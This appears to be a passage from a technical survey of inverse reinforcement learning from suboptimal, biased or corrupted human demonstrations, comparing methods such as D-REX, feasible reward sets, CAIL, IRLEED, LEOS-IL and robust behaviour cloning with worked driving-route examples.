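J\* is the best achievable value, and J(D) is the average value of the demonstrations. e₁ is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the learned policy and those of the optimal one, and e₂ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With γ = 0.95, e₂ = 0.01 contributes 0.4 to the right-hand side. The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrators are bad, since they leave more room for improvement, but checking it requires knowing the true reward.

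D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) showed that, for three runs with different amounts of noise, D-REX's loss is lowest when the middle run's total reward is halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same reward spacing as 0%, 50% and 100%. In ten simulated environments, the paper found that performance instead followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and that the curve differed between environments.

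Their method fits such a curve and trains the reward to match it. On three simulated robots, its rewards correlated with the true reward at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX. But the method estimates the curve using an initial reward inferred from the same demonstrations, so it still treats the demonstrator as a guide to good behaviour. It better estimates how much noise worsens behaviour, but adds no evidence that noise does worsen it.

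### When noise improves behaviour

Brown and colleagues call it a weak assumption that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the clone worse. Their analysis of random errors shows where it breaks down. Suppose the clone picks the best of A available actions with probability c, and a share ν of its actions is then replaced by random ones. The probability of a wrong action is

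(1 − c)(1 − ν) + ν(A − 1)/A.

Each unit of added noise changes the probability of an error by c − 1/A, where c is the probability that the clone picks the best action without noise and A is the number of actions. Noise therefore causes more errors only if the clone picks the best action more often than chance. If the demonstrator acted at random, c = 1/A and noise makes no difference, so D-REX ranks equally good runs in an arbitrary order.

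D-REX's ranking is backwards if the demonstrator chose badly on purpose. For example, the commuter who prefers the back road might use the motorway on 80 trips in 100 to mislead the app. By her own standard, a policy cloned from her trips makes the wrong choice 80% of the time without noise, 65% of the time with half its actions randomised, and 50% of the time when they are all random. D-REX ranks the runs with the most motorway driving highest, because they have the least noise. The optimised policy would take the motorway every day, which is worse for her than the behaviour she demonstrated.

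A skilled demonstrator with the wrong goal causes a different problem. Random steering would probably hit fewer cars than Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver did. D-REX would then learn a reward that favours collisions and might produce a policy that is better than the driver at causing them. The D-REX paper avoids this case by assuming that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps unsuccessfully, to optimise the true reward.

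### Cutting down the possible rewards

A ranking cannot describe two drivers who are equally good overall but know different parts of town. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by assigning each demonstrator a number, ε, which is a declared upper bound on the demonstrator's suboptimality under the true reward. (This is a different group from Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, who studied deceptive policies.)

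The learner keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator's observed behaviour loses no more than ε. These rewards form the feasible reward set.

To make the bounds comparable, Kim and colleagues require all rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all pairs of state and action. They also scale each occupancy measure so that its entries add up to 1. A reward r is then feasible if there are numbers v(s), one for each state, such that

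v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a,

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ r(s, a) dₖ(s, a) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

P gives the probability of each next state, μ gives the probability of starting in each state, and dₖ is the occupancy measure of demonstrator k. The first line ensures that v(s) is at least the best total reward obtainable from state s. The first term of the second line is therefore at least the value of the best policy, on the same scale as the demonstrator's value. Subtracting the demonstrator's value gives an upper limit on its loss, and the second line requires this limit to be no greater than the declared bound.

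Both lines are linear in r and v, so standard linear-programming software can search the whole set. The method doesn't require β or an account of how mistakes arise. Mistakes can be random or systematic, as long as the total loss stays within the bound. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the bound is the normative assumption.

A new demonstrator can remove rewards from the set but never add any. It removes at least one exactly when its loss under some reward still in the set is greater than its declared bound.

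### What a false declaration does

The guarantees assume that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward. A small example shows what happens if they do exclude it. The example has one state and two actions, the back road (action 1) and the motorway (action 2), whose rewards r₁ and r₂ add up to 1. A demonstrator always takes the motorway and declares ε = 0.2.

If the motorway is the better road, the demonstrator loses nothing. Otherwise it loses r₁ − r₂, which equals 1 − 2r₂. The declaration requires

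1 − 2r₂ ≤ 0.2, so r₂ ≥ 0.4.

If the true reward is r = (1, 0), the demonstrator's real loss is 1, and the false bound it declared has removed the true reward from the set. Later demonstrators cannot restore it, however many of them are honest, because the method intersects the sets instead of averaging them. A driver who sincerely overrates her own choices does the same damage as one who lies.

Declaring ε = 1 is always safe, because no loss on this scale can exceed 1. But it gives no information about the rewards, since every value of r₂ from 0 to 1 remains possible.

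With these constraints alone, at least one reward fits any set of declarations, even contradictory ones, so a learner cannot detect a lie by finding that no reward fits. A reward that is the same for every state and action makes all policies equally good, so every demonstrator has a loss of zero and every declaration is satisfied. In the example, r = (0.5, 0.5) always fits.

This constant reward is useless for choosing a policy, so Kim and colleagues add a rule for picking one reward from the set. They choose the one that gives the demonstrators, on average, the largest advantage over a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse. When no natural baseline exists, they suggest a policy that acts at random.

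The selection rule brings back an assumption very close to D-REX's. In the example, a random baseline takes each road half the time, so the motorway driver's advantage over it is (r₂ − r₁)/2. This advantage is largest at r = (0, 1), the opposite of the truth. The rule picks that reward even if the demonstrator declares ε = 1, because the larger set still contains it. A safe declaration therefore keeps the true reward in the set, but the learner may still choose a different one.

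The method also accepts comparisons stating that one policy beats another by at least a given amount, and a trusted comparison can reveal the conflict. Suppose a reliable source reports that the back road is better by at least 0.5. Then r₂ can be at most 0.25, which contradicts the false requirement that it be at least 0.4. No reward satisfies every constraint, so the app can detect that something it was told is wrong, but it still has to work out which source to trust.

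### When the true goal can be recovered

Kim and colleagues measure recovery by the largest gap between the truly optimal policy's performance and the best possible performance under any surviving reward. If this gap is zero, that policy is optimal under every surviving reward. They prove two bounds on the gap, and both require honest declarations.

One bound depends on how close the demonstrators come to optimal behaviour. Take any weighted mixture of their occupancy measures, with their declared bounds averaged using the same weights. The gap is no larger than

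‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε,

where d is the mixture, d\* is the optimal occupancy measure, ε is the averaged bound, and ‖d − d\*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between them. If a driver takes the better of two roads on 95% of trips and declares ε = 0.05, the differences add up to 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.15. Since the result holds for any mixture, several drivers with different weaknesses can together come closer to the optimum than any of them does alone.

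The other bound applies even if no mixture is close to optimal. It requires that for every wrong reward r̃ under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ, some demonstrator k exposes the error. There must be a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal and under which demonstrator k's loss is between εₖ − δ and εₖ. Moving from r′ to r̃ must also raise the value of the optimal policy by more than it raises the demonstrator's value. Writing L(r, d) for the loss of behaviour d under reward r, the proof splits the demonstrator's loss into three parts:

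L(r̃, dₖ) = L(r̃, d\*) + (r̃ − r′) · (d\* − dₖ) + L(r′, dₖ).

The first part is greater than δ, the second is positive and the third is at least εₖ − δ. The total is therefore greater than εₖ, so demonstrator k's declaration rules out r̃. If this holds for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ.

Kim and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient coverage, but it requires more than a demonstration of every correct action. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Bob, pass the same two junctions equally often. Each junction has one good road, with a reward of 0.5, and one bad road. Ann chooses correctly only at the first junction and Bob only at the second. Each loses 0.25 and truthfully declares that loss.

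If the two bad roads instead have a reward of 0.5 each and the good ones have none, Ann and Bob still lose 0.25 each, so this reversed reward also fits their bounds. Together they have shown every correct choice, and their bounds are as tight as they can be while still being true, but the learner cannot tell which half of each driver's behaviour to copy. The theorem does not apply because neither driver's behaviour rules out the reversed reward.

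The bounds have to be both correct and tight. If a demonstrator cautiously declares far more suboptimality than it has, its bound will rule out few reward functions, but if it declares slightly too little, the bound may rule out the true one.

### Where likelihood and ranking go wrong

Maximum-entropy IRL and ranking methods combine all their evidence into a single score, so many weak demonstrations can outweigh a good one. Kim and colleagues prove that both can retain a constant error even when the paper's first guarantee makes the feasible-set error arbitrarily small.

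The proof for maximum entropy again uses one state and two actions, where action 1 is better. Suppose a good demonstrator takes action 1 on 99% of trips and declares ε = 0.01, while two bad demonstrators always take action 2 and honestly declare ε = 1. If the model assigns β = 1 to all three, action 2 appears about twice as often as action 1 in the data, so the estimated reward favours action 2 by about 0.7.

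Trusting the good demonstrator more only raises the number of bad ones needed to mislead the estimate. With β = 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the others, 204 bad demonstrators are enough, by the formula in the proof, to make the estimate favour action 2 by at least 0.5. In the feasible-set method, the bad demonstrators' declarations rule out no rewards, however many of them there are, and the good demonstrator's bound leaves only rewards under which action 2 is ahead by at most about 0.01. This protection depends on the bad demonstrators declaring that they are bad.

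The proof for ranking uses three actions with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A good demonstrator always takes action 1, and a bad one always takes action 3. Two mediocre demonstrators take action 1, say, 1% of the time and action 2 otherwise. The learner receives three comparisons, which rank the good demonstrator and both mediocre ones above the bad one. All three are true, but two mainly favour action 2 and only one favours action 1. Since the rewards must add up to 1, the best fit gives all the reward to action 2.

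This example leaves out the obvious fact that the good demonstrator is better than the mediocre ones. If the learner also receives those two comparisons, the same calculation gives all of the reward to action 1. True rankings can therefore mislead a learner when they are incomplete.

### Tests on portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. The best policy uses every portal correctly. A demonstrator who does not know a portal walks as if it were not there. In one series of demonstrators, each knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal, so none was close to optimal.

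The researchers set ε = 0.1 for every demonstrator and recorded 100 trips from each. They then measured how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
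| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series is more informative because the loss fell by almost 90% without a good demonstrator. Maximum entropy barely improved, since most of the data at any given portal came from demonstrators who ignored it. The result depends on the selection rule as well as the bounds. The rule's assumption held because these demonstrators all wanted to reach the goal and would easily beat a random walker.

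In the language-model experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then tested whether the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

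The feasible-set method preferred the correct answer 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. But the demonstrators' errors were unusually easy to recognise because they all used the same placeholder. The baseline answer consisted entirely of that placeholder, so the selection rule directly taught the model to avoid it. Demonstrators who named a plausible but wrong tool would make a harder test, and a deceptive demonstrator would have good reason to name one.

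### Where the bounds come from

In most applications nobody knows how suboptimal a demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning ε by starting with a loose value and tightening it gradually while watching performance on validation data and how strongly the constraints conflict with the learned reward. This is a reasonable way to find a useful bound when the demonstrators are honest. But if the group includes a deceiver, tightening every bound also forces the deceiver's behaviour to score better under the learned reward. Validation will catch this only if someone other than the deceiver decides what counts as good performance.

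Another option is to estimate each demonstrator's skill from the data. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this without declared bounds, but its method still needs at least one answer from an expert, because the demonstrations alone do not show which of two groups of actions is the good one.

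## Weighting demonstrators by estimated confidence or skill

Pan and colleagues' method is one of several that give good demonstrations more weight than bad ones and estimate the weights during training. These methods differ mainly in how much trusted evidence they need, meaning information about quality that does not depend on the demonstrators' honesty. Early methods used quality labels on a fifth of the data. Recent ones need one answer from an expert, or none, but make stronger assumptions about how demonstrators behave.

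### Confidence labels on part of the data

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, treated the demonstrations as a mixture. A share α of the recorded state–action pairs comes from an optimal policy, and the rest come from worse policies. A labeller gives some of the pairs a confidence score c, the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy. The labeller need not be able to perform the task, just as a basketball fan can judge a play without being able to make it. By Bayes' rule,

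p\*(s, a) = c(s, a) p(s, a) / α,

where p is the frequency of a pair in all the data and p\* is its frequency under the optimal policy. Weighting every pair by c/α therefore turns the mixed data into a sample of optimal behaviour.

Suppose a third of an app's data comes from a good driver who takes the motorway 90% of the time, and the rest comes from worse drivers who take it 30% of the time. The motorway then accounts for half of all recorded choices. The confidence score for a motorway choice is the fraction of those choices made by the good driver, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Dividing this score by the good driver's one-third share of the data gives a weight of 1.8, which raises the motorway's share of choices from 50% to the good driver's 90%.

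Wu and colleagues built two methods on this idea, both extending generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner receives reward for behaviour that the classifier classifies as the demonstrator's.

- 2IWIL, or two-step importance weighting imitation learning, first trains a second classifier to predict the missing confidence scores. A labelled pair with a score of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a good example and 0.4 of a bad one. It then runs GAIL on the weighted data.
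- IC-GAIL skips the prediction step. It mixes the learner's own behaviour with the bad part of the demonstrations, in proportions α and 1 − α, and trains the learner until this mixture matches the full set of demonstrations. The match is exact only if the learner behaves like the optimal policy.

The experiments used simulated robots, with equal amounts of data from one optimal policy and two partly trained ones. A classifier, used in place of a human labeller, scored 20% of the pairs. Both methods clearly outperformed ordinary GAIL. Wu and colleagues report that IC-GAIL came close to optimal performance in four tasks, though it learned more slowly than 2IWIL. Both methods also performed well when the researchers added random noise to the scores on one task.

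The labels define what counts as skill, so random noise is a mild test of the method. If a labeller reports 1 − c instead of c, the motorway's score becomes 0.4, and the average score, which 2IWIL uses to estimate α, becomes two thirds. This gives the motorway a weight of 0.6 and lowers its share from 50% to 30%. The learner then copies the worse drivers exactly, and the classifier fits the false labels as easily as the true ones.

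### A few rankings as a check

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, replaced the scores with a ranking of a few trajectories from worst to best. Their method, CAIL, learns a weight w for every state–action pair. It uses two losses:

- The inner loss, L_in, measures how well the learner imitates the weighted demonstrations.
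- The outer loss, L_out, measures how badly the learned reward reproduces the trusted ranking.

Let θ stand for the learner's parameters, and μ and λ for two step sizes. Each round of training makes three updates:

θ′ = θ − μ ∇θ L_in(θ, w)

w_new = w − λ ∇w L_out(θ′)

θ_new = θ − μ ∇θ L_in(θ, w_new)

The first line takes a trial imitation step with the current weights. The second adjusts the weights so that such a step would reduce the ranking loss. The third returns to the original parameters and takes the real step with the new weights.

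If the inner loss is a weighted sum of a loss ℓⱼ for each pair j, the chain rule shows what the second line does. It changes the weight of pair j by

λμ ∇ℓⱼ(θ) · ∇L_out(θ′).

A pair's weight rises if imitating it also improves the ranking, and falls if imitating it makes the ranking worse. Influence-based data selection methods compare gradients in a similar way.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the outer loss never increases if the two losses pull the parameters in sufficiently similar directions:

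∇L_out(θ_new) · ∇L_in(θ, w_new) ≥ C ‖∇L_in(θ, w_new)‖²

for some constant C ≥ 0, with μ ≤ 2C/L. Here L limits how quickly the gradient of the outer loss can change. Under these conditions, one step changes the outer loss by at most −(μC − Lμ²/2)‖∇L_in‖², which cannot be positive. The proof assumes that the learner skips any step that would violate the condition.

Under further assumptions about smoothness and bounded gradients, after T steps the smallest squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights has an upper bound proportional to 1/√T. A gradient of zero means that small changes to the weights no longer help, but it guarantees the best possible weights only if the outer loss is convex in them. The theorem concerns only how well the learner fits the ranking it receives, so it would also hold for a false ranking.

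The tests used two simulated robots, Reacher and Ant, and a robot arm, both simulated and real, that had to move a bottle past an obstacle. Each task had 200 demonstrated trajectories, and the researchers ranked 10 of them. The inner loss came from adversarial IRL (AIRL), a method related to GAIL that also produces a reward function. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
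|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35.4 | −31.1 |
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −62.9 | −34.3 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −120.6 | −52.4 |
| AIRL, unweighted | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237.0 | −597.8 |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 | 1,526 | −349.5 | −550.2 |
| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 | −1,933.9 | −2,003.7 |
| D-REX | −78.1 | −2,468 | −1,817.2 | −1,538.1 |

CAIL's lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on Ant (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.10). It was significant on Ant when the researchers removed all the optimal demonstrations (p = 0.007). The comparison also put 2IWIL and IC-GAIL at a disadvantage, because they need confidence scores and the researchers had only rankings, which they converted into evenly spaced scores. Some demonstrations were worse than random behaviour, which violated D-REX's assumption about noise.

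CAIL needed very little ranking data. It uses the ranking only to adjust the demonstrations' weights and learns everything else from the demonstrations themselves. On Reacher, it scored −8.0 with two ranked trajectories and −7.8 with all 200. T-REX, which has to learn its whole reward from the ranking, improved from −83.7 to −27.2 with the same increase in data.

CAIL relies on a correct ranking of trajectories to identify skill, and it assumes that whatever helps to reproduce that ranking is also good behaviour elsewhere. Once every ranked trajectory is in the right order by a tiny margin, the ranking loss is zero and the weights stop changing. A ranking of two trajectories can therefore correct only errors that affect the order of those two.

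### Estimating skill without labels

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduces IRLEED, which drops the labels and rankings and requires only a record of which demonstrator produced each trajectory. It assumes that demonstrator i acts on a reward r + bᵢ, where r is the true reward and bᵢ is a personal bias, and chooses actions according to the Boltzmann formula with precision βᵢ. A large bias makes a driver misjudge which road is better, while low precision makes the driver's choices erratic.

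IRLEED fits all these quantities by maximum likelihood. Let dᵢ be the difference between demonstrator i's observed feature counts and those the model predicts. The log-likelihood then has these gradients:

- for the shared reward, the sum of βᵢdᵢ over all demonstrators;
- for the bias of demonstrator i, βᵢdᵢ;
- for the precision of demonstrator i, (r + bᵢ) · dᵢ.

More precise demonstrators have more influence on the shared reward. A demonstrator's precision falls if the model's predicted behaviour earns more than the demonstrator's actual behaviour under the estimated reward.

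The likelihood alone cannot determine the shared reward r, because the predicted behaviour depends only on the product βᵢ(r + bᵢ). With the right biases, any shared reward, even the reverse of the true one, fits the data equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood but is not the only reward that does. They also note that the shared reward could be set to zero and the biases alone could explain all the behaviour.

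Their practical version adds a penalty on the squared size of the biases, which amounts to assuming that every demonstrator's reward is close to a common one. If all precisions are equal and the penalty is weak, the shared reward is the average of the demonstrators' individual rewards. Independent biases tend to cancel in this average, but a bias that most demonstrators share becomes part of the estimated goal.

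In the experiments, the demonstrators' biases were independent. On simulated grids, the researchers drew biases at random around zero for five demonstrators, and IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, three demonstrators had random biases and made erratic choices. Without any practice in the game, IRLEED reached 1.34 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.81 for inverse soft-Q learning, the IRL method it builds on, and 0.84 for ILEED, an earlier cloning method that estimates skill. With clean demonstrations, the three methods were about equal.

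IRLEED also benefited somewhat from mismatched data. Beliaev and Pedarsani added recordings of human players to demonstrations from a trained agent in two Atari games. The recordings came from web-browser screenshots with different colours and timing, and were almost useless on their own. Adding them raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q\*bert, while inverse soft-Q learning barely improved. The researchers give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL.

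### One question to an expert

Pan and colleagues make a different assumption in their method, LEOS-IL. Every demonstrator mixes the same two behaviours, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. If αᵢ is the skill of demonstrator i, the frequency of each state–action pair in its data is

ρᵢ(s, a) = αᵢ ρ\*(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ) ρ₋(s, a),

where ρ\* and ρ₋ are the frequencies under the optimal and suboptimal policies.

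This assumption makes the demonstrator's identity a clue to quality. Suppose one driver has a skill of 0.9 and another 0.1, and they contribute equal amounts of data. An action that only the optimal policy takes comes from the first driver with probability 0.9. LEOS-IL therefore trains a classifier to guess who produced each pair, and builds in the formula that links this guess to the probability that the pair is optimal. Training alternates between two steps:

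1. Holding the skill estimates fixed, it trains the classifier and obtains an optimality score for each pair.
2. It sets each demonstrator's skill to the share of its pairs that score above 0.5.

The method starts with random skill estimates and restarts if they end up nearly identical. It assumes that some pairs in the data almost certainly come from the optimal policy and some almost certainly come from the other policy.

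Even then, the demonstrations don't determine which behaviour is ρ\* and which is ρ₋, because swapping the two and replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ leaves every ρᵢ unchanged. To resolve this, an expert checks the labels of a few pairs, and if most are wrong, the method flips every label. The main experiments used five such checks, but one worked about as well.

The method then trains a policy with a reward that increases with the optimality score, and keeps refining the scores as the policy improves. In their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Pan and colleagues said the method is guaranteed to recover the optimal policy. Their fuller version guarantees this only if, roughly, no policy can get more reward by repeating a few high-scoring actions than by behaving optimally throughout.

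The tests used six simulated demonstrators with 5,000 state–action pairs each. In one test their skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the other from 0.05 to 0.15. The baselines were behaviour cloning, GAIL, ILEED and two GAIL-like methods for imperfect data. The table compares average returns with those of the best baseline in each case.

| Task | LEOS-IL, wide range of skill | Best baseline | LEOS-IL, low skill | Best baseline |
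|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,932 | 1,473 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,751 | 4,336 | 7,335 | 3,976 |
| Swimmer | 305 | 116 | 195 | 49 |
| Walker2d | 3,959 | 1,187 | 2,962 | 1,140 |

On Ant, GAIL trained only on the optimal pairs scored 5,660 and 5,542. LEOS-IL scored slightly higher without information about which pairs were optimal. These scores are averages over the last five saved policies. ILEED's single best policy on Swimmer scored 345 in the wide test, above LEOS-IL's 305, but identifying that policy requires the true reward.

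When the demonstrators' skills varied widely, the estimates were almost exact, with average errors below 0.004. When all demonstrators were poor, the first stage overestimated their skill. On Ant, it estimated skills of 0.15 to 0.25, though it ranked the demonstrators correctly. Between 43% and 79% of the pairs it labeled optimal were optimal, and the second stage raised that share to between 88% and almost 100%.

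These results depend on favourable conditions. The researchers created every demonstrator by mixing the same two policies, which matches the model's assumption exactly. The second stage treats a chosen share of the data as optimal, and they set this share to its true average, 50% in one test and 10% in the other. On Ant with poor demonstrators, setting it to 20% cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757. A user with real demonstrators would need to know roughly how much of the data is good, which is another piece of trusted evidence.

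### Low skill or a different goal?

A driver who splits her trips almost evenly between two roads may be unskilled. If a driver instead takes the slower road 80% of the time, low precision cannot explain her behaviour, because she is choosing consistently. She may have misjudged the traffic, or she may like the view. IRLEED represents both explanations as the same bias, bᵢ, and LEOS-IL would estimate her skill as low in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that her driving alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

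Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, took different goals as the starting point. They contrasted this with earlier work on multiple experts, much of which assumed one shared goal and different levels of reliability. Their method sorts trajectories into clusters, each with its own reward. It begins with random rewards and repeats two steps:

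1. For each trajectory, it computes the probability of belonging to each cluster. This is proportional to the cluster's current share of the data times the probability that its reward gives to the recorded actions.
2. For each cluster, it runs IRL on all the trajectories, weighted by these probabilities, to update the reward.

Suppose one cluster's reward implies taking the motorway with probability 0.8 and another's implies 0.2, and the clusters are equally large. If a driver takes the motorway on four trips out of five, the odds that they belong to the first cluster rather than the second are 0.8³/0.2³, or 64 to 1.

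In a small grid with puddles, the method separated 12 trajectories from two simulated walkers, one who avoided the puddles and one who ignored them. The researchers allowed five clusters, and the method found two distinct policies, with the other three clusters being copies. The researchers then matched the clusters to the walkers by hand.

Another experiment used Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator. One person drove in four styles, avoiding collisions in "Safe" and "Student" and hitting every car they could in "Demolition" and "Nasty". Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used a separate test trajectory to indicate which style the learner should adopt, because the clusters alone do not show this. The learner computes the probability that the test driver belongs to each cluster, averages the clusters' rewards weighted by these probabilities, and optimises the result. The test trajectory was in the "Student"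 style, so success meant avoiding collisions.

Newer methods cluster better but leave this choice open. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Siebert (2026) first group trajectories by how similarly they unfold, without needing to know the number of groups, and then infer rewards. They assume that each trajectory is optimal for some goal, so a clumsy driver could look like a skilled one with unusual preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) separates the constraints that all demonstrators obey from their individual preferences. If every driver had the same bad habit, such a method might mistake the habit for a constraint.

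### Two of three drivers share an unwanted goal

Suppose an app needs to learn the quickest route home, which is the motorway. Mia wants to get home quickly and takes the motorway on 80 of 100 trips. Noor and Omar own a café on the back road and want the app to send drivers past it, so each takes the back road on 80 of 100 trips. All three are equally consistent. With β = 1, Mia's trips imply a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.39, in favour of the motorway, and Noor's and Omar's each imply an equal gap in favour of the back road.

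The pooled data contain 120 motorway trips and 180 back-road trips, so maximum-entropy IRL estimates that the back road's reward is higher by ln(180/120), or about 0.41.

IRLEED uses the identity of each trip's driver, but that does not help here. With all precisions fixed at 1 and a weak penalty on the biases, the shared reward is the average of the three gaps, which favours the back road by 0.46. A stronger penalty moves the estimate towards the pooled figure of 0.41. With the weak penalty, Mia's estimated bias is 1.85 and each café owner's is 0.92, so Mia appears to be the most mistaken even though she is the only driver with the right goal.

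LEOS-IL is less sensitive to the majority. It finds two behaviours, always taking the motorway and always taking the back road. Either Mia has a skill of 0.8 and the others 0.2, or the reverse. Both versions fit the logs equally well, and still would with ten more café owners. LEOS-IL needs only one honest answer about one trip to pick the right version, but it would pick the wrong one if the answer came from Noor.

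Multiple-intention IRL treats each driver's log as one trajectory and finds two goals, one held by a third of the drivers and the other by two thirds. If the app averaged the two rewards by these shares, it would favour the back road by 0.46, the same as IRLEED. If a trusted driver then makes five trips, four of them by motorway, those trips are 64 times as likely under the goal of Mia's cluster as under the other goal. Mia's cluster is half the size of the other, so the odds that the driver belongs to it are 32 to 1. Averaging the two rewards by these odds favours the motorway by 1.30.

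The outcome of 2IWIL depends on the labeller. If an honest labeller gives back-road trips a confidence of zero, 2IWIL discards them and copies the motorway trips.

CAIL starts with equal weights, so its first estimate favours the back road. If a trusted person ranks a few motorway trips above back-road trips, the ranking loss is positive and the weight of every motorway trip rises. With maximum-entropy IRL as the inner step, the estimated reward ranks the roads correctly once each motorway trip counts for just over 1.5 back-road trips, because 120 × 1.5 = 180. The ranking loss then stops raising the weights. A policy that always takes the road with the higher estimated reward would use the motorway every day, but one that follows the Boltzmann formula would split its trips almost evenly.

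In the feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues, the outcome depends partly on whether Noor and Omar declare their suboptimality honestly.

### Performing well where quality is checked

The café owners could do better by learning which trips are checked. If the trusted person ranks only morning trips, Noor and Omar can take the motorway every morning and keep steering the app's evening routes past the café.

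If CAIL's learner has separate parameters for mornings and evenings, the morning ranking has no effect on the evening weights. The gradient of the outer loss with respect to each evening weight is zero, so these weights stay equal and the learner still follows the café owners' majority over Mia. A neural network shares parameters across mornings and evenings, so the morning ranking would influence the evening weights, but it might raise the wrong weights.

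A single trust score for each driver can make matters worse. If an app weights drivers by their share of good choices on checked trips, Noor and Omar score 1 because they prepared for the check by being careful in the morning, while Mia scores 0.8 because she makes honest mistakes at all hours. In the evening, the motorway's weighted share is then (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8)/2.8, or 37%, compared with 40% under equal weights.

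The expert's answer in LEOS-IL has a similar weakness. If both behaviours use the motorway in the morning and differ only in the evening, a morning motorway trip is equally likely under either. With the setting used in the experiments, the trip's optimality score would be about 0.5, and whether the method labels it optimal would depend on estimation noise. Even if the expert correctly says that the trip was good, the method would keep or flip all its labels depending on that noise, so it could end up treating the café owners' evening trips as optimal.

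Random checks are harder to prepare for. Zhang and colleagues ranked 10 of 200 trajectories. If 20 of the 200 were misleading and the 10 were drawn at random after the recording, the chance of missing all 20 would be about 34%. With 50 random checks, it would be about 0.2%. The ranker would still have to recognise a trip past the café as worse than the alternative, which is easy with a stopwatch but much harder in tasks without a reliable measure of quality.

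## When part of the demonstration data is corrupted

Methods from robust statistics, the study of estimation from unreliable data, assume that most of the data is uncorrupted and don't need anyone to judge which trips are good. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to behaviour cloning. In its model, an expert produces N recorded pairs of state and action. An adversary then picks any fraction ε of the records, with ε below one half, and replaces them with arbitrary data. The learner receives the altered data without knowing which records changed.

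This adversary, like Kearns and Li's, can concentrate its false examples on a single situation. For example, with ε = 0.1 and 60,000 records, it can rewrite 6,000 records at one junction.

### A median in place of a mean

Behaviour cloning minimises the average logarithmic loss over all records. Suppose a candidate policy has a loss of 1 on each of nine unaltered records and 100 on a tenth, in which the adversary has replaced the action with one the policy almost never takes. The mean loss is 10.9, and the corrupted record accounts for more than nine tenths of it. Training can lower the mean most quickly by making the false action more likely, which raises the loss on the nine unaltered records.

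The median-of-means estimator splits the records at random into batches, averages the losses in each batch and takes the median of those averages. With five batches of two, four batches have a mean of 1 and the batch with the false record has a mean of 50.5. The median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the false record's loss were a million.

Liu and colleagues use this estimator to compare policies. If ℓⱼ(π) is the average loss of policy π on batch j, their method, Robust Behaviour Cloning, looks for

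π̂ = argmin over π of max over π′ of medianⱼ (ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)).

The median measures how much better an alternative policy π′ does than π on a typical batch. The method chooses π to make the largest such median, over all π′, as small as possible. This maximum is never below zero, because π′ can be π itself. In practice, the algorithm reshuffles the data into batches at every step, finds the batch with the median difference and uses it to improve both policies slightly. This heuristic may not reach the best solution.

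The batch size b must be at most 1/(3ε), so that no more than a third of the batches contain a false record. Each false record falls in only one batch, so at most εN of the N/b batches contain one, which is a share of at most εb. A batch can hold three records when ε = 0.1, but only one when ε = 0.2. Since a batch must hold at least one record, no batch size satisfies the limit once ε exceeds one third, although the definition of the adversary allows any ε below one half.

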